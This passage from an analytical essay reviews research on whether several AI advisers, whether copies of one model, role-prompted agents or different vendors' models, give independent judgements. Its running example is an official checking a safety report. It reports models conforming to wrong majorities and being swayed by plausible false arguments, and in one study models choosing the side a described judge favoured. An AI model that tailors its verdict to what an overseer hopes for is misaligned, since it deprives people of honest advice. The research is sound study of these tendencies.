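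Finally, no person makes a decision in any of these experiments. Accuracy scores depend only on the final answer, but an official could also look at how the copies split. When Hu and colleagues took three-answer votes from Llama on factual questions, the vote was right 52 percent of the time when all three answers agreed and 16 percent when all three differed. A split is therefore a sign that the question is hard for the model, and discussion can remove that sign. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on 250 difficult questions, five copies that discussed each question for three rounds scored 56.7 percent. A vote over 16 separate answers used less compute and scored 58.1 percent, which is no real difference. But the discussion ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4 percent of questions, while five separate answers were unanimously wrong on only 2.4 percent. On about one question in seven, an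 official who saw only the end of the discussion would have found five advisers agreeing on a wrong answer, when separate answers would have shown disagreement.

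## Why an agent adopts another agent's answer

Suppose one of the official's three copies of a model rejects the safety report, reads the other two copies' replies and then approves the report. It may have changed its answer by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. It may have conformed, adopting the others' answer because they stated it. Or their reasons may have persuaded it. If the change was chance, the official learns only that the model is unsure. If the copy conformed, she has one opinion repeated three times. If the others' reasons persuaded it, she has an argument she can check.

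An agent's own explanation is not a reliable guide to why it adopted another agent's answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked two models to explain answers that differed from the ones they gave alone. Llama 3 70B attributed its answer to the other agents in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. The discussion is not a reliable guide either. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that agents rarely state the changes of view that separate queries detect, and Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, likewise found that agents often adopted an answer privately without endorsing it in the discussion.

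### Separating chance, conformity and persuasion

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the three causes by having each agent repeat the second round under different conditions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the first, called self-reflection, it reconsidered without seeing any other answers. In the second, it saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third, it also saw their reasoning.

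When the copy reconsidered its answer alone, in the self-reflection condition, it changed the answer in 37 percent of the 5,200 cases. When it saw the other answers, it changed in 47 percent of cases, but in more than half of those it had also changed when reconsidering alone. Without the self-reflection condition, all of the changes in that 47 percent would have looked like conformity.

Hao and colleagues counted a case as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when working alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing answers without reasons. They came closest to isolating persuasion in cases where the copy kept its answer under both of those conditions and switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

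| What the copy did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Switched after seeing answers only | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Switched only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |

The 960 cases of conformity are 29.3 percent of the 3,277 in which the copy had kept its answer when it was alone. Slightly more of them corrected an error than introduced one. Changes that occurred only after the copy saw reasoning did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, though a difference of 20 cases could easily be chance. The copies that made these changes had already kept their answers when shown only the other answers, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Still, the official can't assume that a copy that changed its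 answer in response to reasoning moved towards the correct one.

The copies did more than count how many peers gave each answer. Hao and colleagues compared copies whose first answers had equal support among their peers. When shown only answers, copies with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 33 percent of the cases where it was among those shown, while copies with a right answer switched to a wrong one in 24 percent. The two rates should have been about equal if the copies had only counted. Seeing the right answer apparently helps a copy recognise it, even without an explanation.

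A peer has to supply the right answer, however. In nearly half of the cases where a copy was wrong and had kept its answer when working alone, none of its peers had the right one. Hao and colleagues also gave copies that had started out wrong a constructed set of four peer answers. When none of the four was right, 5.6 percent of the copies ended up right. This rose to 14.0 percent with one right answer, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. A single dissenter that gives no reasons therefore persuades few of its peers.

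How often a model changes its answer by chance depends on the model and on the wording of the request. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider. On questions where copies of a model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48 percent when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made its own answers more stable.

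Each copy reconsidered its answer alone only once. A copy that kept its answer that time might have changed it on another try, so some of the 960 cases may still be due to chance.

Over all 4,900 questions, the group's majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time both after self-reflection and after the copies read one another's reasoning, though the exchange used 57 percent more tokens. Compared with self-reflection, the exchange corrected the group's answer to 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

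### Reasons that agents read and reasons that they write

Batra and colleagues studied when a copy of a model changes its answer. They tested three small models on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and how to handle risky requests. Three copies of a model answered each question and then discussed it for three rounds. In a matched reflection condition, the copies also had three rounds but didn't see one another's replies.

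The researchers then took the responses in which a copy had changed its answer, went back to the point where it had read the others' replies but had not yet written its own reasoning, and forced it to choose an answer. If this choice matched the answer it eventually gave, the change was fixed before the copy explained it.

| Share of changes fixed before the copy wrote any reasoning | After reading peers | Reflection alone |
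|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

The reflection rates are much lower, so the test does not simply favour early decisions. The extra time also matters little, at least for Qwen, because inserting neutral filler text before the forced choice left the gap intact. Inserting reasoning about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to 5, but mostly because the reflection rate rose to 48 percent, which is hard to interpret.

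In roughly half to two thirds of the changes that followed discussion, the copy made its choice before explaining it. If the copy that rejected the safety report now approves it and writes a page about the backup pump, that page may not have influenced the change.

Batra and colleagues also measured which part of a peer's message had the influence. Let X be the copy's previous answer and Y the answer of a peer that disagrees. The researchers calculated

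m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability that the copy gives each answer next. They compared m after different versions of the peer's message with m when the copy saw no peers. For Qwen, the bare answer raised m by 0.59 and the reasoning without its final line raised it by 1.31. In terms of odds, the bare answer made Y about 1.8 times as likely relative to X, and the reasoning made it 3.7 times as likely. Reasoning therefore accounted for 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69 percent, of the combined effect. For Gemma the share was 60 percent.

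These findings are compatible because most of the influence comes from the reasons a copy reads, while its answer is often fixed before it writes any reasoning of its own. A model processes its peers' arguments as it reads them, so an argument can change its answer before it writes a word. A person can likewise be convinced by a proof while reading it and explain why only afterwards.

So an early decision is not necessarily conformity, nor is it necessarily good judgement, since a copy could accept a bad argument just as quickly. The 69 percent figure may overstate the effect of reasons, because the researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer, and a worked solution usually reveals its answer before the last line. Part of the influence credited to reasoning may therefore come from knowing the peer's answer.

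In another experiment, Hao and colleagues tested how good a peer's reasons have to be for a model to adopt its answer. They showed a model a correct answer, presented as its own previous answer, and then a wrong answer from one peer. The peer gave only the answer, insisted that it was correct, added text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, or gave a plausible but false argument.

| Adopted the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
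|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with insistence | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates don't generalize to ordinary discussions. The differences between the rows are more informative. Empty reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, which suggests that DeepSeek responded more to the content. But all three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with a plausible argument. An AI adviser assigned to defend a false claim will try to write such an argument.

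Whether a copy accepts an argument also depends partly on who it is told wrote it, not only on the argument's merits. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's reply as the copy's own previous reply, without changing a word, the odds shifted towards that reply by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the reply to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

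The researchers also described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. All three models responded more to the record than to the title. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving an agent a record of good answers may therefore influence the others more than giving it an impressive job title, though an invented record would mislead the group.

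### Following the majority

Weng and colleagues tested conformity in a design based on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people heard several others give the same wrong answer before giving their own. A model answered a question after seeing answers, without reasons, that the researchers had written for six other agents. When all six answers were the same wrong one, the largest models from five model families missed between 10 percent (Llama 3.1 405B) and 40 percent (Gemma 2 27B) of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The much smaller Qwen2-7B missed 95 percent.

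Four of these five large models lost more of their right answers when the six agents had been right before, but Gemma 2 27B lost fewer. After the agents had answered five earlier questions correctly, GPT-4o lost 38 percent of its right answers, compared with 24 percent without that history. For Llama 3 70B, the figure rose from 15 to 44 percent. These increases agree with Batra and colleagues' finding about track records. They are partly sensible, because people also listen more to colleagues who are usually right.

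The study's most striking result on majority size comes from a test in which the majority had been wrong on earlier questions and then gave the right answer. Llama 3 70B lost 69.9 percent of its right answers when all six agents agreed and 32.6 percent when only three did. These errors came from rejecting the majority's correct answer rather than from following it. The researchers reduced the majority by giving some of the six agents the opposite history, so the agents' track records changed along with the size of the majority.

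Weng and colleagues report that larger majorities generally had more influence in the trusting version of the test too. But dissent did not always help. With Qwen2-72B, the share of right answers lost rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when one of the six agents disagreed with the others, whereas in experiments on people, a single dissenter usually makes it easier to resist the majority. The models tested date from 2024. The researchers did not ask them the same question twice without peers, so some of the lost answers may be chance changes of the kind Hao and colleagues measured.

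Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, let agents argue freely about logic puzzles. In each puzzle, some players always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either, and the agents have to work out which is which from the players' statements. The agents discussed one player at a time, then each decided whether to revise its answer.

Agents that started in a majority with the right answer finished with it more than 97 percent of the time. Among those that started in a majority with the wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that pressure from the majority suppresses correction. But these agents already shared the majority's wrong answer and may have kept it because they couldn't solve the puzzle. The study had no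 condition in which agents reconsidered alone.

Wu and colleagues also had another model rate how sound each argument was. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, while the others usually did so less than 55 percent of the time. This is partly built into the task, since a sound argument about a logic puzzle leads to the right answer. Still, an agent's ability to tell sound arguments from weak ones seems to matter more than how the discussion is organised. Changing the order of discussion, adding a second pass and showing agents one another's confidence made little difference.

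### How much independence survives

The three causes lead to different amounts of shared error, and Batra and colleagues measured the result. Compared with a vote on the first answers, discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for both Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 for Llama, though the Llama gain could be due to chance. But agents also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection. The difference was 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama, whose rate was 11.8 percent of questions after reflection and 19.2 percent after discussion.

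Most of the agreement came from copies joining an existing majority. When copies started split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases. This need not be harmful, because the original majority is often right. When it was wrong, though, Qwen and Llama each ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76 percent of the time. Without any exchange, this happened 54 percent of the time for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama.

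Batra and colleagues also ran longer discussions and calculated the effective number of independent voters, the measure of overlapping errors introduced earlier. After twelve rounds, three copies that had discussed the question were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for three copies that had only reflected.

These figures cover only questions on which the copies disagreed at first. Excluding the questions that all three initially got right or wrong together makes the copies look more independent than they are. Over all questions with a reference answer, three copies were worth 1.07 voters after three rounds of discussion and between 1.27 and 1.62 after three rounds of reflection. The copies had little independence to begin with, and discussion removed most of it.

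People in groups also influence one another, so some loss of independence is normal. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared AI agents with people using records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents discuss the puzzle. All the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

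Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51.1 percent reached full agreement. The matching AI groups did so 85.2 percent of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 95.6 percent with it on. Shao chose to focus on these 45 groups after seeing the results, but a comparison based on the answers submitted in 98 human groups gave almost the same gaps.

Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another to measure how much of the agreement came from discussion. With reasoning off, agreement fell from 87 to 31 percent, so discussion had produced most of it. Discussion had spread both right and wrong answers. Hiding the messages lowered the share of groups that agreed on the right answer from 55 to 26 percent, and the share that agreed on a wrong one from 32 to 5 percent.

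With reasoning on, 91 percent of the groups agreed when the agents saw no messages, and all of those groups chose the right answer. The agents had apparently dropped their assigned answers and solved the puzzle separately. When they could see messages, all the groups agreed, but 12 percent agreed on a wrong answer. Nearly all the agreement would have occurred without discussion, but an observer who saw only the final answers would have credited it to a very persuasive one.

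Rewording the puzzle removed this advantage. With reasoning on, 99 percent of the groups still agreed, but 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not hide the messages in this version, so the copies may have made the same mistake separately or passed it to one another.

### Agents that keep their answers

Shao's agents did not always converge too readily. In a very small test with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a question with no right answer, the agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had.

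*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found similar firmness in newer models that chose their own positions. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on politics and society. Some groups used copies of one GPT-5.6 model, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined a GPT-5.6 model with Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Across these groups, agents ended with the option they first chose in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons.

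Their language was much easier to change. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with a peer in 71 to 96 percent of replies, while those told to be hostile did so in 10 to 19 percent. In another test with 300 cases, Qian privately told one agent to oppose its partner's conclusion. The partners' rate of strong agreement fell from 50.0 to 6.3 percent, but they changed their option only 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent in ordinary discussions. The partners didn't know that the opposition was assigned, so they can't have discounted it for that reason.

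An agent may rarely change its answer because it thinks independently or because other agents rarely disagree with it. Qian's counts suggest that the second reason explains much of the stability. Most replies expressed strong agreement even with no instruction about tone. In discussions between two agents, an agent changed its option about 1 percent of the time after a reply that strongly agreed with it. After a reply that leaned towards disagreement, it changed its option in more than 20 percent of turns if both agents were GPT-5.6 models and about 12 percent in mixed pairs. The agents chose when to disagree, so these rates don't prove that disagreement caused the changes, but they do show that the agents were more open to changing their answers than the overall figure suggests.

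Hao and colleagues' results support this reading. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions and copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337, compared with 1,048 for the older GPT-4o. But the newer models were not consistently better at keeping their answers when copies disagreed. In disagreements where copies had kept their answers when on their own, DeepSeek's adopted a peer's answer after seeing it in 22 percent of cases, GPT-4o's in 29 percent, and Qwen's in 39 percent.

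Agents may also keep an answer just because they have already given it. Before stating an answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose a probability of 46 percent. Once its answer was in the prompt, the probability was 93 percent. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78 to 99 percent. Qian attributes these increases to stating an answer, not to the discussion, which fits the extra weight that copies gave to text labelled as their own. A first answer chosen partly by chance could become fixed in this way.

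Qian suggests that agents rarely changed their minds because they all had the same prompt and much the same knowledge. In one exception, an agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, a reading the agent had not considered. If all three of the official's copies had read the wiring diagram and missed the shared circuit, they would have just as little to tell one another. They would approve the report both before and after the discussion without any of them conforming, and she would still have only one model's opinion.

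## Whether an assigned role changes what a model gets wrong

If three identical copies have all missed the shared circuit, the official can at least give them different prompts. A role prompt may change an agent's tone, so that it sounds harsher about the same report. It may change the agent's arguments, so that it lists weaknesses instead of strengths. Or it may change the pattern of errors, so that one copy catches a flaw that another misses. A majority vote becomes more reliable only if the errors change, because only the agents' answers are counted. New arguments can still help the official, who may find something in them that she can check.

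### Instructions to disagree

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* includes a test in which an affirmative and a negative agent must find Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3. The affirmative agent averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative agent wrongly objected that her average speed couldn't be found without knowing the length of the hill. It then divided the total distance by the total time and got the right answer, 1.5. So an objection that an agent was told to make can be wrong and still lead an agent to redo the work.

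The researchers chose 200 trick questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 percent on them with a single answer, 29.5 percent with a majority vote and 37.0 percent with debate. Because the model's single answer was wrong 74 percent of the time, an order to contradict it was usually good advice. That order would usually be bad advice if an adviser judged most safety reports correctly. The researchers also describe a general temperature setting of zero. If they used it for the vote too, the vote combined nearly identical answers. On two sets of ordinary arithmetic problems, debate beat a single step-by-step answer by 3.6 and 4.8 points, but the researchers did not compare it with a vote there.

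They also had the agents translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, with instructions that ranged from reaching full consensus on every point to disagreeing on every point. Agents told to disagree on every point opposed each other 98.8 percent of the time, but a more moderate instruction gave better translations. In the default prompt, they told the agents only that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer.

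The translation results also show that wording changes much more easily than errors do. On a scale where higher scores mean less overlap in wording, an agent's first and later translations scored 19.3 when it revised alone, while the two sides' translations in a debate scored 49.7. Yet the rate of translations that defied common sense fell only from 29.0 to 24.8 percent.

### When an agent drops its role

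An instruction to disagree is unlikely to change an agent's errors if the agent stops following it. In role drift, an agent assigned a view moves back towards the view the model gives without the assignment. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, observed this in political debates between agents with Republican and Democratic life stories. They added a default agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", to show the model's own leaning. The agents discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and between rounds each privately rated how serious the problem was.

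The default agent kept its position while the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The partisans moved in the same direction even when the default agent was absent. Two Republican agents talking only to each other also became more moderate, although neither had heard a Democratic argument.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's own leaning caused the drift by changing that leaning. They asked a partisan agent 100 questions about politics, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the underlying model on the answers. Agents given the same life stories as before then shifted towards the model's new leaning. This is better evidence than the debates alone, because the prompts stayed the same and only the weights changed.

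Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found a similar pattern with newer models. Republican agents moved towards the neutral agent, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. In interviews, where nobody opposed them, Republican agents with detailed personas gave answers that fitted the role between 89 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the persona's gender. So an official who tests a role by questioning one copy alone may not discover that the copy will abandon the role in discussion.

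The two studies had different results for like-minded agents. Bandaru and colleagues found that agents of the same party hardened each other's views on some topics. They had another model score what the agents said in public, whereas the earlier study used the agents' private ratings, and this may partly explain the difference. Neither study measured errors. If an agent drifts towards the model's own view, its answer would improve when that view is right, but a useful objection would be lost when it is wrong.

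Some agents never take up their assigned role. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models from six families draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every character, including a Libertarian, a Pragmatist and a digital rights expert. Half of the sessions also had an adversary called the Hegemon. It voted against 94 percent of provisions when Z-AI's model played it and against none when Mistral's did. When Mistral's model or one called Elephant Alpha played the Hegemon, even its opening proposals looked like those of a cooperative character. Those proposals came before the discussion began, so no other agent could have talked it out of its role.

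An official could therefore give the same prompt to two vendors' models and get a relentless critic from one and a supporter from the other. She can find out which she has by reading the assigned critic's first reply before she starts a discussion.

The adversary, called the Hegemon, had no detectable effect on which topics the constitutions covered or on their novelty, measured as distance from the text of existing human law, even where it opposed nearly everything. This is partly because its single vote could not defeat a provision. But the Hegemon could also propose text, and it supplied 7 percent of the clauses traceable to a character. Most of the others supplied about 15 percent each but attended twice as many sessions, so the Hegemon contributed roughly its share. The digital rights expert supplied 36 percent. It always spoke first because the software ran the characters in alphabetical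 order of file name, and this gave it more influence on the text than the adversarial role gave the Hegemon.

Discussion as a whole left novelty unchanged but shifted the topics a little. For example, provisions on equality and non-discrimination rose from 4.2 to 6.9 percent of clauses, while those on transparency fell from 14.3 to 11.5 percent. Ricaud and Galushko had only 20 sessions with the Hegemon, spread over six model families, so they could have missed an effect of that size. Because a constitution has no answer key, their experiment tests whether an adversary changes a document, not whether the adversary would catch a mistake.

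### A reluctant advocate

A model that keeps to its assigned role may still argue poorly for a position it rejects. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which predates the study on human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. To measure a model's prior belief, they asked it each question five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. They call this measure relatively weak, and it shows only that a model answers consistently.

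The models then debated one another and argued both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Carro and colleagues rated their persuasiveness from wins and losses, much as chess federations rate players. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. When they argued without an opponent, they also persuaded the judge more often from that side.

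The opposite held when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments instead of deciding a debate. Each comparison was between two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's prior belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often picked the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. A model arguing against its prior belief may therefore write better arguments and still lose the debate.

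One possible reason is that the judge, Haiku, also favored particular answers. On average, it chose the same answer in 84.5 percent of its judgments on a question, even though the debaters and their sides changed. If Haiku favored the same answers as the debaters, a model that defended its own belief was often defending Haiku's preferred answer as well, which would raise its win rate without making its arguments any better. This would not explain why GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments on the other side.

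Suppose the official asks a copy of the model that would approve the report to attack it. The attack may be clear and well supported by evidence, yet lose to another copy's defense of approval. That is the right result if the report is sound, but if the model has overlooked the circuit, the attack is correct and its defeat would wrongly reassure her. This experiment can't show how often that would happen, because it used questions of opinion, which have no right answers. People may also respond to the arguments differently than Haiku did.

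The same study also gives a reason to assign sides. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose opinions conflicted with its prior belief, then let it choose which side to defend. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely departed from their own answers when no judge was described. An adviser that is free to object may therefore keep quiet if the official has told it that she hopes to approve the report, and instructing it to object removes that choice.

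When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in five of the six model pairings. If an advocate always replies last, some of its success may come from the speaking order.

### Roles that change the errors

Some prompts do change which questions a model gets wrong. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked three models, under each of 31 personas, which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen personas were "practitioners", most with a particular way of reading, such as a postcolonial critic, a psychoanalyst or a fact-checker. The other thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver, a nurse and a sixteenth-century pirate. The figures below combine each persona's answers from all three models.

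| | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Correlation between two personas' errors | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Both of two personas wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |

Upravitelev and colleagues describe the practitioners' errors as 19 percent less correlated, though the reduction is 16 percent when measured from the lay correlation. Under the formula for the effective number of independent voters, thirteen advisers would be equivalent to 2.3 voters at the practitioners' correlation and 2.0 at the lay correlation.

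Random answering can also lower the correlation. One of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, had the lowest correlations in the study, but its personas were right only about 57 percent of the time, and their vote was right only 61 percent of the time. But randomness does not seem to explain the difference between the two groups of personas. When the researchers asked each question ten times, practitioners and lay people gave their usual answer about equally often, roughly 82 percent of the time. The practitioners' roles apparently moved some of their errors to different stories.

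The benefit was small, since a lead of 0.7 points is one or two stories out of 200. With Gemma, another of the three models, the lay people's vote was slightly better. The study also had no condition without personas, so it can't show that either kind of role beats a plain prompt. Choosing the best roles didn't help either. A search for the best small group found eight combinations of persona and model that scored 82.0 percent on the stories used to choose them. On 400 new stories they scored 70.5 percent, and a vote of all the personas scored 70.25 percent. If an official picks roles because they did well on a few dozen old reports, those roles may only have been lucky.

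Stronger evidence comes from prompts that assign different checks. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked models to judge proofs of difficult competition problems. Small models often accepted flawed proofs, either by repeating the bad step as if it were valid or by supplying a missing argument themselves without reporting the gap.

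The researchers had an AI coding tool search for prompts that would make the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs, and it produced twelve. One tells the model to look for a counterexample to every lemma, and another to check that each conclusion follows from its premises. A third, called Proof Repair, tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. This uses the model's tendency to fill gaps. At least one of the twelve prompts led the model to the correct error in 137 of the 140 proofs. The strictest single prompt, Extreme Skeptic, which tells the model to start by assuming the proof is wrong, did so in 108.

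Those two figures overstate the value of variety, because twelve attempts with one prompt would also catch more than a single attempt. The prompts also rejected correct proofs, and some rejected more than a third of them. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set that had to accept good proofs as well. This system runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and it accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

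This mixture was more accurate than the best single prompt repeated twelve times, which used the same amount of compute, and its verdicts changed less when the researchers ran it again. Both results held for both models, even though the researchers chose the repeated prompt's voting threshold afterwards to suit it. When the researchers merged all the instructions into one prompt and ran it once, the model did about as well as with an ordinary prompt, though this also took far fewer calls than the mixture.

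Part of the mixture's advantage may come from tuning, because the search tool could learn from graded proofs. But the gains carried over to models not used in the search. On one set of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5 to 85.2 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to accepting good proofs and rejecting bad ones.

### Why different checks may work better than different attitudes

Giving copies of a model different attitudes can add little to their vote. Suppose the official's three copies all read the report in the same way and give it the same score s, from 0 to 1, for how faulty it seems. Their roles change only how high s has to be before they object, with the lenient copy objecting above 0.8, the ordinary copy above 0.5 and the suspicious copy above 0.2. At least two of them object exactly when s is above 0.5, so the majority always agrees with the ordinary copy. The other two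 add nothing to the vote, even though the three copies often disagree.

If none of the three copies has detected the shared circuit, s is low for all of them. An even more suspicious copy might object, but it would also object to many sound reports.

Copies of a model can get different results when each is assigned a different check. For example, one copy might trace the power supply of every safety device, another recalculate how fast the tanks warm up, and a third compare the maintenance records with the schedule. The first may find a fault that the others had no reason to look for. Assigning separate checks works when the model can find the fault but does not do so when given a general request, which is how Naik and colleagues interpret the small models' failures.

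A copy given a check to do can also report that it found no problem, so its objection is evidence of one, whereas a copy required to object would do so either way. And it produces something specific, such as a list of devices and the circuits that supply them, which the official can compare with the diagram.

A majority vote would discard such a finding if only one copy looked for it. The proof-checking system partly avoids this problem because five objections out of twelve are enough to reject a proof.

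A role can combine an attitude with a check. One of the eight proof-checking prompts describes an extremely sceptical professor, but it also includes an instruction to reject a proof only for a specific flaw that the model can't repair. Likewise, the personas that diversified errors in the story experiment were mostly those with a method of reading, such as a fact-checker, rather than those with only an attitude, such as a pirate.

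Someone has to know which checks to assign, though. The search for proof-checking prompts relied on flawed proofs whose errors another model, GPT-5 Mini, had already marked using a correct proof and a grading guide. A new kind of chemical store may fail in a way that nobody has listed. Checks that work well for one model may also work less well for another. With the same twelve error-finding prompts, Qwen3.5-35B found only 90 of the 140 errors.

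### A diagnostic panel with a built-in challenger

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, combines both approaches, because its Dr. Challenger is a devil's advocate with specific things to look for. In one published case, a woman had breathlessness and thickened tissue around her organs, and the panel's leading diagnosis was an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement would point to a rare blood disorder instead, but agreed to a cheaper blood test first. When the test was normal, the panel moved the blood disorder to the top of its list and ordered X-rays of her legs.

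Nori and colleagues compared several versions of the system with the same models working alone. With no limit on spending, the panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, to 81.9 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. It also cut the average cost of tests by about 40 percent, to $4,735. Most of the other models improved significantly, and weaker ones tended to gain more.

The researchers credit part of the improvement to Dr. Challenger, because in the cases they read by hand the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 alone kept to its first impression. But they give the same credit to Dr. Hypothesis, which keeps a ranked list of diagnoses. Their main example is Dr. Hypothesis's suggestion that a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal might have been exposed to a toxin there. A direct question then revealed that he had drunk hand sanitiser.

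Nori and colleagues report no test that removed Dr. Challenger and kept the other four roles. The versions they compared differed in other ways, such as whether the panel could order tests, whether it tracked its spending and whether several panels worked in parallel. They also compared asking questions in batches with asking them one at a time, and found no difference in accuracy. To isolate the challenger's effect, they would need to run the panel without it, and again with a fifth doctor who reviews the case but is not told to oppose anything. They would also need to include patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition. Their cases had none, so the study could not measure how often the panel raises a false alarm, which is the main risk of a doctor whose job is to object.

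## Assigned roles compared with models from different vendors

The official could write different prompts for three copies of one model, or she could take advice from three companies' models. Models from different vendors share many of their errors, which makes it much easier for different prompts to produce advice as good as theirs. If the vendors' models made independent mistakes, prompts would have little chance of doing so.

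### How alike different vendors' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

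These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. At a rate of 60 percent, the official's two advisers would disagree in two out of five joint failures, which would warn her. But she can only approve or reject a safety report, so two wrong advisers always give the same verdict, and only a difference in their reasons could warn her.

Kim and colleagues also examined what made models' errors more alike. After controlling for accuracy, they found that two models from the same company agreed on a wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first set, and 6.6 points more often in the second. Accuracy had a larger effect in the first set, where raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation raised agreement by about 5.5 points. An office that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore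 get three that make similar mistakes.

The nine AI judges that Kohli found to be equivalent to 2.18 independent voters show the same pattern. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same company, though only two pairs shared a company. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

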